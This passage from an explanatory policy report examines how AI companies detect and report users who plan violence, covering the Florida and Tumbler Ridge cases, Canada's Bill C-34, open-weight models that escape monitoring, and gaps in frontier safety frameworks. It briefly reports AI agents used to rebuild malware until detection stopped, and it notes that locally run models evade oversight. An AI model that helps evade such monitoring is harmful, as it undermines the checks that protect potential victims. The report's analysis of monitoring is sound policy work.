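The company exposes a plot only if its software flags the conversation, a reviewer recognises the danger, the company decides to report it, and the police act in time. If each step has a 50 percent chance of happening, *q* is only about 6 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, *q* is about 41 percent. A company with excellent detection software may therefore expose few plots if it rarely reports what it finds.

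### Reports that reached the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles these steps. Automated systems look for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context, and a small number of serious cases get a fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Most violations lead to a ban or another measure that involves only the user.

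In one Florida case, a 25-year-old bank analyst told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to abduct and kill his former girlfriend, whom he had been stalking. According to Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026), OpenAI's systems detected the messages, the information reached the FBI, and local investigators treated them as preparation for a serious crime. He pleaded guilty, and IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans To Murder* (2026) reports that he received eight years' probation.

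Anthropic reported users to the police at least twice in the second half of 2026, according to press accounts described in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). On a Friday in August, a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned him. He said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September. Six weeks later, a Florida woman told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and deputies arrested her at home on a felony charge. She said she used Claude as a diary.

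OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million users. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It cited the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

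These cases show that companies can alert police before anyone is hurt, though it is impossible to know which of the users would have acted. In each case, one person stated a violent intention. None involved a group using AI to compare prices or arrange transport, which earlier evidence suggests monitoring is much less likely to detect. *q* is therefore probably lowest for the organising work that would let a group shrink.

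Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had automatically banned accounts linked to a North Korean malware campaign before their owners could send any requests. An early ban denies the group one source of help, but members who are not in custody can look for another.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most serious known failure was a failure to alert the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school. DW reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

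OpenAI had detected the shooter's conversations. The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed them, that they described scenarios involving gun violence, and that some of the employees wanted to call the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold for a credible and imminent threat. The shooter then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

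Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had in the preceding months loosened its criteria for referring cases (O'Leary, 2026). A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the case. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, since the police would have had to find grounds to act and keep watching for eight months.

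In a different accusation against OpenAI, a woman's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have stopped him. That defence would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because staff had read the conversations and argued over them.

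### The rules since then

The companies wrote most of the new rules themselves. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but did not commit to particular figures. It also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with users who seem fixated on violence. The company may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting a user, so outsiders cannot judge its decisions not to report.

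JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Bill C-34, proposed by Canada's government, would require AI companies to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, and that it is uncertain whether current law requires them to report at all. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to alert the federal police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Chatbot services would also have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to hurt others and direct them to human help. The bill had not passed by late September, when British Columbia's attorney general was also asking for changes to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in paNOW's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), thinks existing offences and the bill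 would be enough.

Civil-liberties campaigners object that such a law would expose ordinary people's private thoughts. *The Safe Social Media Act* (2026), by the Canadian legal charity JCCF, argues that the bill would lead to extensive monitoring of private AI conversations. The government answers that services would not have to look proactively for all harmful content. The objection still has force, because a company can hardly interrupt a dangerous conversation without some system for recognising one.

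Companies that report users too readily also burden the police. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and one in a million is planning violence. A filter that catches 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would flag 450 plotters and about 500,000 other people. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but a company that risks a heavy penalty for not reporting a user may pass many of them on to the police. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes one proposal of this kind, which would let Florida fine companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes.

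### Chat records in court

Even if nobody reads a conversation at the time, investigators may obtain it later. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that governments made 146 requests for user content in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other account information and 28 emergency requests. The page doesn't report how many concerned violence.

American courts are seeing more chatbot conversations as evidence. IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence in US Court* (2026) points out that a chat with an AI system lacks the legal privilege that protects a conversation with a lawyer. The *Washington Post*, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), calls chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data".

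A chat log can give prosecutors an exact record of what a person asked and when, which an informer's testimony often lacks. It could also show how a group divided its work, as captured account books did for older organisations. The leaders Shapiro describes held their own records, but a group using a hosted service leaves a copy of its chats with a company that may cooperate with the police.

Records of AI use found after a crime mainly help to convict people. ASIS notes that ChatGPT's role in the January 2025 Las Vegas explosion came to light through logs examined in the investigation, when the attacker was already dead. The threat of prosecution does little to deter someone who expects to die, although such logs may lead police to surviving accomplices. The threat should deter fraudsters and extortionists more, because they want to stay free to spend the money.

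### Models without a provider

If a group runs an open-weight model on its own computer, *q* is zero. Fishman wrote in War on the Rocks that these models are less powerful than the best ones but still highly effective. Broekaert and Clarke list open models as one of two problems that counterterrorism agencies should not overlook. Stolen access to a hosted model weakens monitoring less, because the company can still read the requests, though it may attribute them to the wrong customer.

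How much protection hosted services give depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the leading ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models caught up after about three months on average, and at the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind. Monitoring the use of a newly dangerous ability on hosted services therefore gives defenders a limited time to prepare before people can use a similar ability unmonitored.

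That time may be longer than the benchmarks suggest. Members of criminal forums found that the open models they could run were slower and less capable than mainstream services. The largest open models need expensive hardware, and many people rent access to them from hosting companies, which could also monitor for misuse. Even so, a policy that relies only on monitoring by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will cover a shrinking share of the models a small group could use.

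### What defenders gain

Monitoring the conversations of hundreds of millions of people requires AI, because no human staff could read them all. Other defenders have also measured gains from using AI, but few of their measurements concern small violent groups.

- In network defence, the US research agency DARPA held a contest in 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.
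- In policing, Avon and Somerset Police in England tried a tool that went through the evidence in 27 complex cases in 30 hours, work that would have taken a person an estimated 81 years. The comparison measures speed and leaves open how much the tool missed.
- In payments, the US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it to recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. This was software for spotting suspicious transactions, an older kind of AI than agents.

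The police example is the most relevant to group size, because AI saves police the same sort of reading and sorting that it saves a criminal group. A small team may now be able to handle an investigation that was once too large for it. But AI helps only after police have seized something to read, and smaller groups may leave them fewer phones and witnesses.

Attackers can also automate their response to better defences. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operator whose AI agents checked whether security products detected the operator's malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. New detections used to force attackers to spend time and money on new tools. Anthropic concludes that AI has, at least in theory, shifted that burden back to defenders. It also worries that attackers could evade detections faster than defenders can write them.

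Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on how quickly defenders act on what it finds. The attacker who broke into 600 network devices succeeded mainly against owners who had neglected basic security, and a tool that finds more flaws would not have helped those owners if they never installed the fixes. Banks and software companies can change one central system for all their customers. Small organisations with nobody in charge of security may suffer most of the harm and get little of the benefit.

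### What the safety frameworks cover

AI companies list the dangers they prepare for in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework sets thresholds for certain capabilities, and the company commits to strengthening safeguards or holding a model back if it reaches one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar list of risks for signatories to assess. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the 2025 versions in the table may differ from those now in force.

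| Document | Misuse it singles out | Closest it comes to organising |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help with obtaining and deploying such weapons |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | "Long-range autonomy", which OpenAI studies but has set no threshold for |
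| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Help that a model gives towards those harms |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | The same three as Google DeepMind | Long-term planning and tool use, listed as features that can add to a risk |

The three companies' documents also cover dangers from AI itself, such as automated AI research, and the EU code covers loss of control. None of the four has a separate threshold for coordination or logistics. Help with organising counts when it serves a biological weapon or, in most of the documents, a cyberattack. An agent that arranged the people, vehicles and money for a conventional attack would not reach any of these thresholds, however much labour it saved. Companies forbid such use in their terms of service, but those terms govern customers'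 conduct and do not require companies to measure what a model could help customers do. The EU code could still cover such an agent, because it also calls for companies to look for other serious risks to public safety.

State laws are making these lists more important. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Critics doubt that companies should write the lists. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI laboratories have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that societies once made for nuclear and other dangerous systems, and that these decisions need democratic debate.

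### Whether organising needs its own threshold

The case for a threshold begins with how common conventional attacks are. Ryan Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, so companies should weigh how likely an attack is as well as how bad it could be. He wants them to treat conventional threats as about as important as weapons of mass destruction and to hire specialists in both. GAO's tests partly support him, because all four leading platforms produced feasible plans for conventional attacks.

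Anthropic's experience with hackers supports the same conclusion. The company writes that commentators focus on AI developing new exploits, but that the greater danger is attackers working faster and more widely at every stage of an operation with fewer resources. A threshold based only on exceptional technical skill could miss a model whose main contribution was to run thirty ordinary break-ins at once. A threshold for help with organising would also oblige companies to test how much AI helps people organise, which no public test appears to have measured separately.

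However, organising is the service customers pay for. A company can block detailed questions about dangerous viruses and inconvenience few people, but stopping an agent from drawing up schedules and ordering supplies would ruin the product. A threshold is useful only if crossing it triggers a safeguard, and it is hard to say what that safeguard would be for organising. Closer monitoring is one possibility, but it would mean searching the paperwork of millions of businesses, nearly all of them lawful, to find a few fronts.

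The harm may also be too small for these frameworks, which cover catastrophes. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Paris attacks of 2015, among the deadliest conventional attacks in recent European history, killed 130 people. More frequent attacks could still add up to a severe total, but the evidence that larger groups attack more often comes from organisations that had willing members as well as labour, so it may not apply to a small group that gets only labour from AI.

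The objections are strong against a threshold that would make models refuse ordinary organising work, but much weaker against one that would trigger further testing and stricter checks on who is running large teams of agents. Companies already accept that biological and cyber attacks could be catastrophic and test for them, so they could start by adding organising tasks to those tests. If the results showed a large gain in a group's effective size, the companies would have evidence for extending the tests to conventional attacks.
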